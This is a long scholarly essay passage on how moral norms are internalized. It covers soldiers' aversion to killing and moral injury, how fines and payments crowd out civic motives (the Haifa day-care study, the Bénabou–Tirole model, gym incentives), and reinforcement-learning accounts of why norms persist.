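Grossman's better argument is that other evidence points the same way. He says that 90% of the 27,000 muskets recovered after the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863 were loaded, and that over half of the loaded ones held more than one charge. Since soldiers spent nearly all their time loading and very little firing, he infers that many of them kept loading to avoid having to shoot. But the muskets don't establish why so much went wrong with firing at Gettysburg. A soldier might also have carried a loaded musket while he waited for an order, or failed to notice a misfire in the noise and smoke and rammed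 in another charge.

Kilner offers the 1993 Battle of Mogadishu as evidence that conditioning works. A few hundred American soldiers lost 18 men and killed an estimated 300 to 1,000 Somalis. One of the Americans, Jason Moore, said afterwards that the fighting had felt like shooting at a moving target range. His description fits Grossman's theory closely, but the casualty figures are weaker support because the Americans also had helicopters, better equipment and far more training of every kind.

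Without Marshall's figures, nobody knows how many soldiers in earlier wars were unwilling to kill, or how much the new ranges changed that. There is better evidence that some aversion existed. Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues, who surveyed American soldiers during the war, wrote that most men had to overcome "an initial moral repugnance" before they could kill, and that men in combat hid the feeling and seldom discussed it. This was the researchers' judgement rather than a measurement, but they had no theory about firing rates to defend.

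The reports of wild shooting are consistent with Stouffer, because soldiers who fire at bushes in a panic are not looking at a person they are about to kill. A soldier can also fire and deliberately miss. Firing rates were therefore a poor measure of willingness to kill, whether they were high or low.

### Learned or innate

Marshall described soldiers' aversion to killing as learned, whereas Grossman thinks people are born with it. He points out that rattlesnakes wrestle each other instead of biting and that horned animals butt heads with their own kind but gore other species.

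Many animals do kill members of their own species. Lions and wolves do, and in the 1970s Jane Goodall watched one band of chimpanzees wipe out another. In a 2008 essay, Engen objected that natural selection does not make animals spare one another for the good of the species. Restraint evolves where fighting to the death would be too dangerous even for the winner, and it need not evolve elsewhere. He also thought Milgram's results cast doubt on any strong resistance to killing, since ordinary people overcame it so easily. That goes too far, because many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and begged to stop while they obeyed. They apparently had a real aversion that was weaker than the pressure on them.

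Some people even come to enjoy violence. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, suggests that combatants who find violence exciting are less likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Most people could still have an inborn aversion to killing, varying in strength. But the military evidence can be explained without one, because a norm that nearly every parent teaches would produce the same reluctance in nearly every recruit.

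### After the killing

How soldiers feel years later is better evidence about the ban on killing than how many of them fired, because guilt suggests that they still accept the ban. Psychologists use the term moral injury for lasting distress caused by doing, witnessing or suffering something that violates one's own moral beliefs. The US Army's Walter Reed research institute announced that it had spent four years developing training to help leaders protect soldiers from moral injury (WRAIR, 2025).

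Many American veterans have reason to feel such distress. *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* reports that 40–65% of Army and Marine veterans of the Iraq War said they had killed an enemy. About 15% of the Army veterans and 30% of the Marines said they had killed a noncombatant.

In 2010 Shira Maguen and colleagues reported on 2,797 soldiers whom the Army had screened after they returned from Iraq. Those who had killed, or thought their actions had killed someone, had more symptoms of PTSD, more anger and more trouble with alcohol. This remained true after the researchers allowed for other combat experience. But according to *Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds*, they measured that experience with only three questions: whether the soldier had been wounded, had seen dead bodies, or had seen someone killed. Soldiers who kill have usually been in longer and more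 dangerous fighting, and these questions cannot fully account for that.

Guilt seems to explain part of the link. *Assessment of Moral Injury in Veterans and Active Duty Military Personnel* describes a study of 190 American combat veterans in which those who had done things they considered wrong had more symptoms of PTSD and were more often suicidal, partly because they felt guiltier. *Treatment for Moral Injury* therefore recommends therapy that deals directly with guilt and self-forgiveness. The study measured guilt and symptoms at the same time, so depression could also have made the veterans judge themselves more harshly.

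A much larger Norwegian study, *Killing in Combat as a Potentially Morally Injurious Event* (Nordstrand, Noll and colleagues, 2025), compared veterans of a United Nations peacekeeping force in Lebanon with veterans of NATO-led combat operations in Afghanistan, and found that the effect of killing depends on the mission. *Soldiers in combat can kill without moral injury* (Young, 2025) describes the two missions, and *For soldiers killing is part of the job* (Cosmos) reports how many of the veterans had killed.

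| | Lebanon | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Period of service | 1978–1998 | 2001–2011 |
| Purpose | Keeping order | Defeating an enemy |
| Deadly force | Only in self-defence, as a last resort | An expected part of the mission |
| Veterans in the study | 10,605 | 4,053 |
| Reported having killed | 156 (1.5%) | 532 (13.1%) |
| Mental health of those who had killed, compared with the rest | Worse | No difference found |

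Nordstrand and colleagues found that peacekeepers who had killed reported more PTSD symptoms, depression, anxiety and drinking, and a lower quality of life. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for threats to the veterans' own lives and for deaths or injuries the veterans had witnessed. Among the Afghanistan veterans, killing made no detectable difference to any of these measures. The Afghanistan group included more than three times as many people who had killed, so a shortage of cases does not explain the result.

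In the Norwegian SciTech News article *Soldiers can cope with killing*, Nordstrand said that killing mainly harms soldiers when it violates the norms of the group and the mission. A peacekeeper who shoots someone has done what he was there to prevent, whereas a soldier who does so in Afghanistan has done what his comrades and commanders expected. On this view, the norm against killing resembles the conditional norms that Bicchieri describes, which people follow because they believe that others follow them and expect them to do the same.

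But the two groups differed in other ways. The peacekeepers answered the questions much longer after their service, so more could have happened to them since. The soldiers Norway sent to Afghanistan were professionals who, according to *'Playing war'*, often knew each other and had trained together. They also had fewer problems than the peacekeepers after experiences that didn't involve violating their own norms, such as coming under threat. Nordstrand attributes that to their training and preparation. If preparation made these soldiers more resilient in general, it may also partly explain why killing affected them less. And since killing was so rare in Lebanon, the few cases may have been unusually disturbing.

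The American results also fit poorly with the idea that permission is enough. Soldiers in Iraq were fighting a war in which their commanders expected them to kill, yet those who killed reported more distress. One possible reason is that more of them had killed civilians, which their own rules forbade. Even a killing within the rules can trouble someone for years. Ethics and Armed Forces (2025) describes a US Marine who shot a 12-year-old Afghan boy who was firing at him and his comrades. The Marine could not get over it, although nobody could blame him ethically, legally or tactically.

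### Bypassed, removed or set aside

Kilner, a US Army officer, thinks modern training bypasses the norm against killing. A conditioned soldier fires before making a moral decision, and makes it only afterwards, when he thinks about what he did. Kilner quotes a young veteran of Somalia who had "absolutely no ethical or moral problems" with shooting people at the time. Years later he thought about the wives and children of the people he had shot, and was most upset by how easy the shooting had been. He also said he had received medals for acts that would have sent him to jail at home.

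This veteran had evidently kept the norm against killing, since otherwise he would have had nothing to feel guilty about. His experience fits Kilner's explanation well. But Kilner chose his examples to support his argument, so they can't be used to judge how common such guilt is. Kilner also claims that the new training has increased psychological trauma among veterans, but he doesn't cite the evidence this would require, a comparison of soldiers who had killed with and without such training.

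The Afghanistan veterans killed without measurable harm to their mental health, but there is no reason to think they went home believing that killing was acceptable. Many may have seen what they did as an exception to a norm they still held. A questionnaire about depression and drinking cannot confirm this, because someone who had stopped caring about killing would also report no distress. To find out, researchers would need to ask veterans which killings they consider wrong, and why.

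Reflex training is therefore better evidence that people can act against an internalized norm than that they can lose it. Desensitization and group loyalty might weaken the norm itself more, but the studies of veterans did not measure them separately.

### What armies owe their soldiers

Kilner thinks reflex training helps soldiers survive, and he does not want armies to give it up. He argues that leaders who train people to kill also owe them an explanation of when killing is right, so that they can live with having killed. He proposes an explanation based on self-defence, which he expects most American soldiers to accept. He acknowledges the worry that soldiers who think about morality may hesitate in battle.

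In terms of self-determination theory, Kilner wants soldiers to fit killing in war into their other values before they have to do it. The Norwegian results give him some support, because soldiers with a clear mission to fight did better than peacekeepers. But the study did not test whether explanations help. An army also has an interest in telling its soldiers that their killing is justified. Surber's account of training suggests that such assurances can discourage soldiers from asking whether a particular war is just, a question some philosophers say soldiers have a duty to ask.

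Surber has also argued that this kind of conditioning violates soldiers' dignity. She holds that people have a right to control the essential parts of their lives, including the decision whether to kill someone. Training that makes shooting automatic takes that decision away. Volunteering does not solve the problem, in her view, because people cannot give up this right. Engen's objections do not apply to this argument, because it does not depend on an inborn resistance to killing.

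How much control a soldier keeps depends on how automatic the reflex is. Grossman himself says that in military and police work the right choice is often not to shoot, and a soldier who can still hold his fire when a civilian appears has kept some control. Someone who gives consent more weight than Surber does could also reply that a volunteer already made the essential decision by enlisting. That reply is weaker for conscripts and for recruits who weren't told what the training was meant to do.

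Armies also need soldiers to internalize limits on killing, such as sparing civilians and prisoners. In 2004 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study that gave little weight to soldiers' own moral judgement and recommended clear rules, orders and strict punishment. But a soldier who spares prisoners only because he fears punishment may kill them when no officer is there.

The Red Cross changed its advice in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018). It still considered rules and training in the law necessary, but concluded that soldiers show restraint more reliably when they see it as part of who they are, for example as a matter of professional honour. It also found that junior sergeants and corporals, who live alongside the soldiers, strongly influence what those soldiers regard as acceptable. This agrees with research on children and students in which reasons and relationships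 mattered as well as sanctions. The evidence on soldiers is less direct, however, because researchers can rarely observe how soldiers treat prisoners and must rely largely on what soldiers say.

Loyalty to a small group can weaken restraint as well as strengthen it. In the US Army's "Warrior Ethos", soldiers promise to put the mission first, never accept defeat, never quit and never leave a fallen comrade. They promise nothing about civilians or prisoners, and a soldier who takes the ethos seriously might think it disloyal to stop a friend from shooting a captive. One proposal is to add a fifth promise, to step in when a comrade is about to break the laws of war.

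## Fines, payments and civic duty, from 2000

Few civilians go through anything like basic training. Governments that want people to pay their taxes, and hospitals that want them to give blood, rely on fines, payments and people's sense of duty. Economists usually assumed that these motives add together, so someone who feels she ought to give blood will be even more likely to do so if the hospital pays her.

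Richard Titmuss, a British researcher on social policy, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying donors could reduce the supply of blood by encouraging a "market mentality" in people who would have given it freely. Few economists believed him. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, think their doubts were reasonable at the time, because there was little hard evidence that moral motives affect economic behaviour and even less that payment weakens them.

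In 1997 the Swiss economist Bruno Frey gave the idea its present name, crowding out, for when an incentive weakens a moral or social motive. That year he and Felix Oberholzer-Gee also published a survey of Swiss residents who might have to live near a nuclear waste site. About half said they would accept the site, but only about a quarter did when the question included compensation. These were only survey answers, and economists wanted to see what people did when real money was at stake.

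### A fine for collecting children late

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract set no penalty for this. For four weeks in early 1998, the researchers counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, the managers of six randomly chosen centres posted a notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. They added the fines to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels. At the start of the seventeenth week, they cancelled the fine without explanation.

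The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine in force) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–12 (fine in force) | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| 13–16 (fine in force) | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and hardly fell in the four weeks after it ended. The study covered only ten centres, but the average number of late arrivals a week rose by at least five in each of the six centres that had the fine. It rose in only one of the other four, by less than one. If the fine had made no difference, a random draw of six centres would pick the six with the largest increases only once in 210 times.

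The fine was about what a babysitter charged for half an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have made parents punctual. The puzzle is why a small fine made them later than no fine at all, and why they kept coming late after it was removed.

### Why the parents came later

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations assumes that the parents are entirely selfish. Before the fine, they limited how often they were late because they did not know how a manager would respond, and she might refuse to keep their child. When she announced a small fine, they concluded that she was lenient and that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Cancelling the fine gave them no reason to think she had become stricter. The explanation also fits the timing, since the average dipped to 6.5 in the first week of the fine and then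 climbed over several weeks, as it would if parents were gradually testing how much they could get away with.

The other explanation is that the fine changed a norm. At first parents may have seen the teacher who waited as doing them a favour, and thought it wrong to take advantage of her. Once there was a charge, waiting became a service they could buy as often as they liked without feeling guilty. This explains why more parents came late, but the old restraint should have returned when the fine ended and the teacher was again waiting for free. To explain why it did not, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

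Neither explanation requires that fines destroy moral motives, though people often cite the study as proof that they do. In the first, the parents had no such motive to lose. In the second, a mother may still believe that she should not exploit someone's kindness, but no longer think the teacher is being kind. She would still hurry if a friend were minding her child for free, whereas if the fine had made her less considerate in general, she would keep the friend waiting too. Nobody observed the parents outside the centres, so we don't know which they would do.

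### Testing the result again

After the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested changes to the design, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. They used the same fine in six of the centres, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein telephone them to check. Late arrivals again rose under the fine, and this time they rose further after it ended.

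The researchers now had records for each family, and lateness increased most in families that had already been late most often. This is consistent with the fine leading parents to use extra time they had always wanted. If the fine had mainly damaged the conscience of the most punctual parents, their lateness should have increased most. But both studies came from the same two researchers in the same country, and each tested a fine at only six centres.

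In 2020, Cherie Metcalf and three colleagues described the day-care situation to people online, randomly varied whether it included a fine, and asked them what they would do. They did the same for reporting income to the tax authorities. In both cases, people said they would comply more under a fine and return to their earlier behaviour once it ended. There was very little sign that the fine crowded out moral concerns.

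This is evidence against the idea that small fines usually backfire, but it is not a direct replication because nobody had to leave work early or pay anything. People are also bad at predicting such effects, as Murayama and colleagues found when they asked about payment for a game. A parent in Haifa might have said beforehand that a fine would make her punctual.

In a field experiment with a public radio station, Chao (2015) found that offering donors gifts such as a mug or tote bag, as many charities do, can reduce the share of people who donate. He thinks the gifts draw attention away from the reasons for giving. Chao published a paper on the subject in 2017. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments, including one by Chao. FORRT's replication database lists that experiment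 as successfully replicated in its entry *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*. The project did not repeat the radio campaign, because it covered only online experiments. The effects in its replications averaged 45% of the original size, which suggests that first estimates in this field tend to be too high.

Incentives may mainly discourage people who are already generous. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received a private benefit for donating up to a fixed amount. Those who gave more than that amount without the benefit gave 13% less when it was offered. They may have taken the limit as a sign of how much was enough. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports a similar pattern from three experiments and a donation campaign among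 22,468 adults. Drawing attention to an incentive worked better on people with little motivation to give than on those with a lot.

### A model of payment and reputation

Payment can reduce giving even if donors care about the cause as much as ever. Bénabou and Tirole showed how in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). In their model, a woman who gives blood may care about patients, want the money, and want to be seen as someone who cares. Other people see how much she gives but not why. Giving a lot without pay is good evidence that she cares, but if the hospital pays her, she may only want the money, so giving does less for her reputation.

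In a simple version of the model, the amount a person gives is

a = (vₐ + vᵧ·y) / k + μₐ·ρ(y), where ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + θ²y²)

Here vₐ is how much she values the act itself, y is the payment for each unit she gives, vᵧ is how much she values money, and k is how steeply the effort of giving rises. μₐ is how much she cares about looking public-spirited, and ρ(y) is how far observers treat her giving as evidence that she is public-spirited. ρ(y) equals 1 when there is no payment and shrinks as the payment grows, faster when θ is large, meaning that people differ more in how much they want money than in how much they care about the cause. The full model also subtracts a term for looking greedy.

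Bénabou and Tirole illustrate this with an average person for whom vₐ = 4, vᵧ = 3, k = 1, θ = 0.2 and μₐ = 44, in arbitrary units.

- With no payment she gives 4 + 0 + 44 = 48.
- With a payment of 5 she gives 4 + 15 + 22 = 41.
- With a payment of 15 she gives 4 + 45 + 4.4 = 53.4.

The payment of 5 adds 15 to her reasons for giving but removes half of the 44 that came from reputation, so she gives less. A payment of 15 removes nearly all of the 44 but adds more than it removes. The smaller payment reduces her giving only because she cares a great deal about how she looks. If μₐ were 20 instead of 44, she would give 24 without payment and 29 with a payment of 5, and no payment would reduce her giving.

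The same formula applies to self-image if people remember what they did better than why they did it. A donor who accepted payment then cannot later be sure that she is generous. This is close to Bem's theory of self-perception, and it would mean that payment could backfire even when nobody else is watching.

Several findings fit the model. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could give the money to charity. Among men, the figures were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the increase with payment could easily be due to chance. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that appearing caring matters more to women. This explanation came after the results, and each percentage comes from only about 40 people. But if the offer of payment had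 simply made women care less about patients, it is hard to explain why more of them agreed when they could give the money away.

Switzerland made voting easier, without paying anyone, by introducing postal voting, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Patricia Funk found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communities. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a study of American volunteer firefighters that measured concern for reputation directly. Small stipends increased attendance at fires among those who cared little about their image, but had no effect on those who cared a lot.

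In this model, vₐ never changes, so the person who gives 41 when paid would go back to 48 as soon as the payment stopped. The model therefore describes how payment can hide a motive, but it cannot explain why the parents in Haifa kept coming late after the fine ended.

### Whether paid behaviour lasts

Stephan Meier tested whether matching donations has a lasting effect on giving. He studied 11,379 students in Switzerland, whose university asked them each semester to give to two funds for needy students. For one semester, some of them had their donations matched. More of them gave while the matching lasted, but afterwards they were less likely to give than the other students. Over the whole period, the two groups' average donations hardly differed.

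People can also do more of an activity after being paid for it than they did before. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid students to use their university gym and checked the electronic entry records. In Chicago, 80 of 120 students received $25 for going once within a week, and 40 of them were then offered another $100 for going eight more times in four weeks. In San Diego, all 156 students in the analysis received $175 for coming to three health checks, but some also had to visit the gym once within a month, and others eight times. Because everyone in San Diego received the same sum, the money itself could not explain differences between the groups there. The table shows average visits per week, and the "after" figures cover seven weeks in Chicago and thirteen in San Diego.

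| Visits required | Chicago: before | Chicago: after | San Diego: before | San Diego: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| One | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Eight | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.52 | 1.46 |

The students who had to go to the gym eight times went at least twice as often afterwards as before, and their attendance did not clearly decline before the academic year ended. One visit was not enough to produce this effect, so it did not come just from finding out where the gym was. All of the gain came from students who had rarely exercised. Those who already went every week went slightly less afterwards, possibly because of crowding out, but this group included only 13 students in Chicago and 11 in San Diego.

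Later trials were less encouraging. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy ran a similar programme for students at Berkeley, and the gains had largely faded after the winter holiday. Quartz's *the surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a trial with 836 people who had just joined a gym. Some were promised a $30 or $60 gift card for nine visits in six weeks, and the rest got $30 however often they went. Average attendance fell in every group, from about two visits in the first week to one a week after eight weeks, with no significant difference between the groups. Case Western Reserve University (2017), where one of the researchers worked, reported that the rewards had no lasting effect either.

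This does not quite contradict Charness and Gneezy, because the rewards were smaller and the new members had already decided to exercise. But in 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes, most of which included small rewards, on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Nearly half of the programmes increased visits while they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. Paying people to exercise therefore usually seems to produce an increase that mostly disappears within weeks or months of the last payment.

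Few of these studies found people exercising less than if nobody had ever paid them. *Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation for Weight Loss* (2017) surveyed people before and after two programmes that paid them to lose weight, and found no sign that the payments had weakened their own motivation. But a student who keeps going to the gym after the payments stop may still not think that people ought to exercise.

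### Fines and laws that strengthen a norm

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments by economists and found that incentives sometimes strengthened moral motives but more often weakened them. They think much depends on what people conclude about whoever imposes the incentive, and on whether the incentive makes the situation seem like a market or a matter of duty.

In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, one person invested money with another, who decided how much to return. The investor could threaten a fine for returning too little. When investors chose not to threaten a fine, recipients returned 60% of what they could have kept. When investors demanded most of the gains and threatened a fine, recipients returned only 22%, and nearly half returned nothing. When investors asked for a fair share, the threat made no significant difference. This suggests that people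 resent a fine used to enforce a greedy demand. But a greedy demand also costs more to meet, so some recipients may have calculated that paying the fine was cheaper.

Fines work better when they come from people who gain nothing by them. In some experiments, members of a group could pay to fine those who had contributed little to a common fund. The researchers reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody who imposed a fine could benefit if the person they fined contributed more later. People who were fined did contribute more in later rounds. A wish to avoid another fine could explain this, but in other experiments verbal criticism with no financial penalty also raised contributions, which suggests that shame plays a part.

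A fine can also reassure people who are already willing to cooperate but fear that others will take advantage of them. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan contributed more to a common fund when experimenters told them that others would be punished for not contributing, even though they faced no punishment themselves. A tax authority that pursues evaders may reassure honest taxpayers in the same way.

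The effect of a fine also depends on who chose it. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld found that a mild fine hardly changed what Swiss students contributed when the experimenter imposed it, but greatly improved compliance when the students had voted for it. Groups that vote for a fine may be more cooperative to begin with, but their members also learn from the vote that the others disapprove of free riding. In an Italian experiment, a weak incentive increased the effect of a stated obligation to contribute, but a strong incentive without the obligation had no effect. The notice in Haifa announced a charge and did not mention the teachers who had to wait.

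IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* similarly concludes that rewards are more likely to backfire when they look like payment for a service than when they look like thanks. Crowding out can be a reason for governments to use larger incentives as well as smaller ones. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the policymaker to a doctor who finds that a drug is weaker than she thought, and who may stop prescribing it or may need to raise the dose.

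In a well-known case, Ireland's levy on plastic shopping bags, a small charge and a social norm seem to have changed behaviour together. The government introduced the levy in 2002, at 15 cents a bag, after a publicity campaign about litter. Bag use fell by more than 90%, and carrying a plastic bag soon became embarrassing. The charge itself must explain some of the fall, since use later gradually rose and the government raised the levy to 22 cents in 2007. Because Ireland has kept the levy, nobody knows how many shoppers would still bring their own bags without it.

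## Learning models of how a rule gains value of its own, from the 2010s

Whether Irish shoppers would keep bringing their own bags without the levy depends partly on what they learned from it. Some may work out each time that a bag from home saves them 22 cents, while others may pick one up without thinking about money. Psychologists describe this difference with mathematical models of reinforcement learning, drawn largely from computer science, in which actions followed by reward become more likely. With these models, the behaviourists' explanation of good conduct can be stated precisely enough to see what it leaves out.

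### Planning and cached values

In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) used two kinds of learning to explain moral judgement. A planner knows what each action leads to and chooses the one with the best expected results. A caching learner stores a number, called a cached value, for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest number. The cached value reflects past rewards, but the learner keeps no record of what they were. For example, a girl who plans may leave a toy truck alone because she expects her father to be angry if she takes it, while one who relies on a cached value may leave it alone because taking it feels bad, even if she expects nothing to happen.

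Planning takes more effort than caching, which is quick but can go wrong when circumstances change. In a standard experiment, researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food, feed them until they want no more, and then return them to the lever. Under some conditions the rats keep pressing out of habit, as a caching learner would, and under others they behave more like planners. Such habits are harder to demonstrate in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had practised pressing a button for snacks over several days kept pressing when they were full. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to produce such habits.

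For moral conduct, Cushman relies partly on an experiment he and three colleagues published in 2012. They had people perform pretend harmful acts, such as hitting an experimenter's false leg with a hammer or firing a replica gun at his face. Participants' blood vessels narrowed more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar harmless movements. The participants knew nobody would get hurt, and watching should have brought the same injuries to mind, so the aversion seems to be to the act itself.

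Most of the participants had presumably never shot anyone, so Cushman suggests that people also acquire cached values by watching others or hearing what happens to them. This is plausible but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any upbringing could have produced the aversion. An aversion also differs from a norm, since many people would hate to cut into a body but do not think surgeons do wrong. The theory also implies that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge the same act differently, and there is little evidence that they do.

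### Why a cached value fades

A simple rule for updating a cached value is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current value of the action, r is the reward that follows it, and α, the learning rate, is the share of the gap between r and V that the learner closes each time. Suppose the girl's father praises her whenever she gives back a toy. Praise counts as 1, α is 0.2 and V starts at 0. The first time, V rises to 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. The second time, it rises to 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36. After the tenth time he stops praising her, so r becomes 0.

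| Times she has given back a toy | Praise | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.36 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.89 |
| 11 | No | 0.71 |
| 15 | No | 0.29 |
| 20 | No | 0.10 |

A lower learning rate only slows the rise and fall. With α at 0.02, the value would take about 110 praised occasions to reach 0.89 and as many unpraised ones to fall to 0.10. A norm that a child learned slowly would therefore still fade, though it could take years.

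In more advanced models, the learner treats reaching a valuable action as a reward in itself, so the steps that lead to it gain value too. This is close to what the behaviourists called secondary reinforcement, and it explains how a child could come to value an early step such as walking over to the other child. But the whole chain of steps loses its value once the final reward stops.

### Four ways a norm could last

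A prohibition can last because the learner never tests it. If the father scolds the girl ten times for grabbing, the value of grabbing falls to −0.89. The learning rule changes only the values of actions she performs, so if she never grabs again, the value stays at −0.89 even if nobody would scold her now. This formalizes the explanation of why Solomon's dogs kept jumping. It also implies that a few unpunished lapses would greatly weaken the prohibition, and ten would bring the value back to about −0.10. The parents in Haifa, who came later and later as they found out how little lateness cost, fit this pattern.

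If this is the main reason norms last, prohibitions should outlast demands to do something. The Iowa children followed "don't" requests far more eagerly than "do" requests, but leaving toys alone is less work than tidying up, and the mothers were still enforcing both.

Another possibility is that irregular reward makes the behaviour last. Experiments usually find that behaviour rewarded only some of the time persists longer once the reward ends than behaviour rewarded every time. In 1939 Lloyd Humphreys trained people to blink at a signal by following it with a puff of air. After the puffs stopped, those who had got them only half the time went on blinking longer than those who had got them every time. Simple caching predicts the opposite. If the father praises the girl only half the time, V hovers around 0.5, so her good behaviour should disappear sooner once the praise ends.

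A likely reason is that learners also judge whether conditions have changed. Someone who has always received a reward notices the first time it fails to come. For someone rewarded half the time, any five attempts have a 1 in 32 chance of all going unrewarded even if nothing has changed. Since parents praise irregularly, a child may take a long time to realize the praise has ended. But this can't explain why people keep to a norm when they know nobody will reward or punish them.

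Guilt could replace the punishment. In the formula, r would then include the girl's own reaction. If the truck gives her pleasure worth 0.5 and taking it makes her feel guilt worth −1, the value of taking it settles at −0.5 even if her father no longer punishes her. But if she feels guilty only because he used to punish her, the guilt should fade by the same arithmetic, so it needs some other source to last.

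The psychologist James Blair proposed an account that Cushman adopts. Like Hoffman, Blair starts from the discomfort people feel at someone else's distress, and he argues that they learn to dislike whatever usually causes it. The boy's crying can therefore still teach the girl not to grab after the father has left the room. Blair's evidence is that people with psychopathy react less to signs of distress and are also worse at learning to avoid actions with bad results. His account predicts that norms against hurting people should last better than norms about tidiness. Imagined distress may have a similar effect. When people are told what a rejected option would have paid, brain signals track the missed reward as well as the real one, and help predict the next choice. The girl might therefore keep the value of grabbing low by picturing the boy in tears, although these experiments concerned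 money, not norms.

The last possibility is that what the person finds rewarding has itself changed. Kish Bar-On and Lamm explain that, in economists' terms, an internalized norm becomes part of a person's utility function, the formula for everything she wants. She then values following the norm in itself, as she values money or toys. That value does not fade when outside reward stops, because it was never an estimate of that reward. This explanation describes the outcome but not how the change happens. Bardach and Murayama describe how a new source of reward can take over, but in their account the source is curiosity rather than a norm. Shard theory, a later hypothesis about how people and AI models acquire values, is an attempt to explain the change.

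These explanations make different predictions.

| Why the norm lasts | After the person learns that sanctions have ended | After several unpunished breaches | In an unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never tests the prohibition | Mostly continues | Fades | Weak |
| Reward was irregular | Mostly stops | Fades | Weak |
| Guilt with its own source | Continues | Continues | Continues if she sees a victim |
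| A change in what she finds rewarding | Continues | Continues | Continues, by new means if necessary |

Existing studies test these predictions one at a time. In the traffic-light experiment, most people obeyed an unfamiliar rule even though breaking it carried no penalty and harmed no one. Irregular reward and sympathy for a victim don't explain that well, but a cached value for obeying rules in general could. The children who cheated in Mills's contest may have been lenient because an unpunished breach weakened the norm, but dissonance theory explains their leniency equally well. To separate the explanations, a study would have to follow one norm in the same people through all three conditions.

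### Habits of virtue

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether people who have learned that cooperating benefits them stay generous when it doesn't. They had 96 people at a Harvard laboratory play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earned 4 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 5.

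In one environment, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so cooperation could earn more than defection. Against a partner who copied the other player's last move, someone who always cooperated would earn 32 points on average, and someone who always defected would earn 12. In the other environment, the chance of another round was 1 in 8 and defecting against a cooperator earned 6 points, so the averages would be about 4.6 and 6.1. People learned to cooperate in the first environment and to defect in the second.

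After about 50 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes, everyone played several one-off games with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, a person decides how much of a sum to give to someone who can do nothing in return. People from the cooperative environment gave 22.7%, and the others gave 9.5%. The researchers had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperators were no richer than the others.

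The researchers assigned whole sessions to an environment, and with only six sessions, a few unusual groups could have affected the result. But they found a similar difference, 27.4% against 16.5%, when 237 people online gave to strangers who had not played the earlier games. Without a neutral group, nobody can tell whether cooperating made people more generous or defecting made them less generous.

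A cached value for pressing the "cooperate" key would not carry over to the dictator game. Cushman argues that people can also cache values for abstract choices, such as deciding to help someone, and a value of that kind might carry over. Peysakhovich and Rand think their participants had internalised a norm, because in a second experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment also spent more of their own money punishing selfish strangers.

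A follow-up supports the generosity result but not the punishment result. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand had 516 people play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. For most of them, a central authority inspected contributions at random and fined anyone who gave less than the maximum. Afterwards, those who had faced fines gave 32.4% in a dictator game and the rest gave 25.3%, but those who had faced fines were not significantly more willing to punish selfishness. Stagnaro and colleagues conclude that people pick up more a habit of giving than a belief about what others ought to do. The difference in giving was clear only among people who played the dictator game first, but it was in the opposite direction from crowding out.

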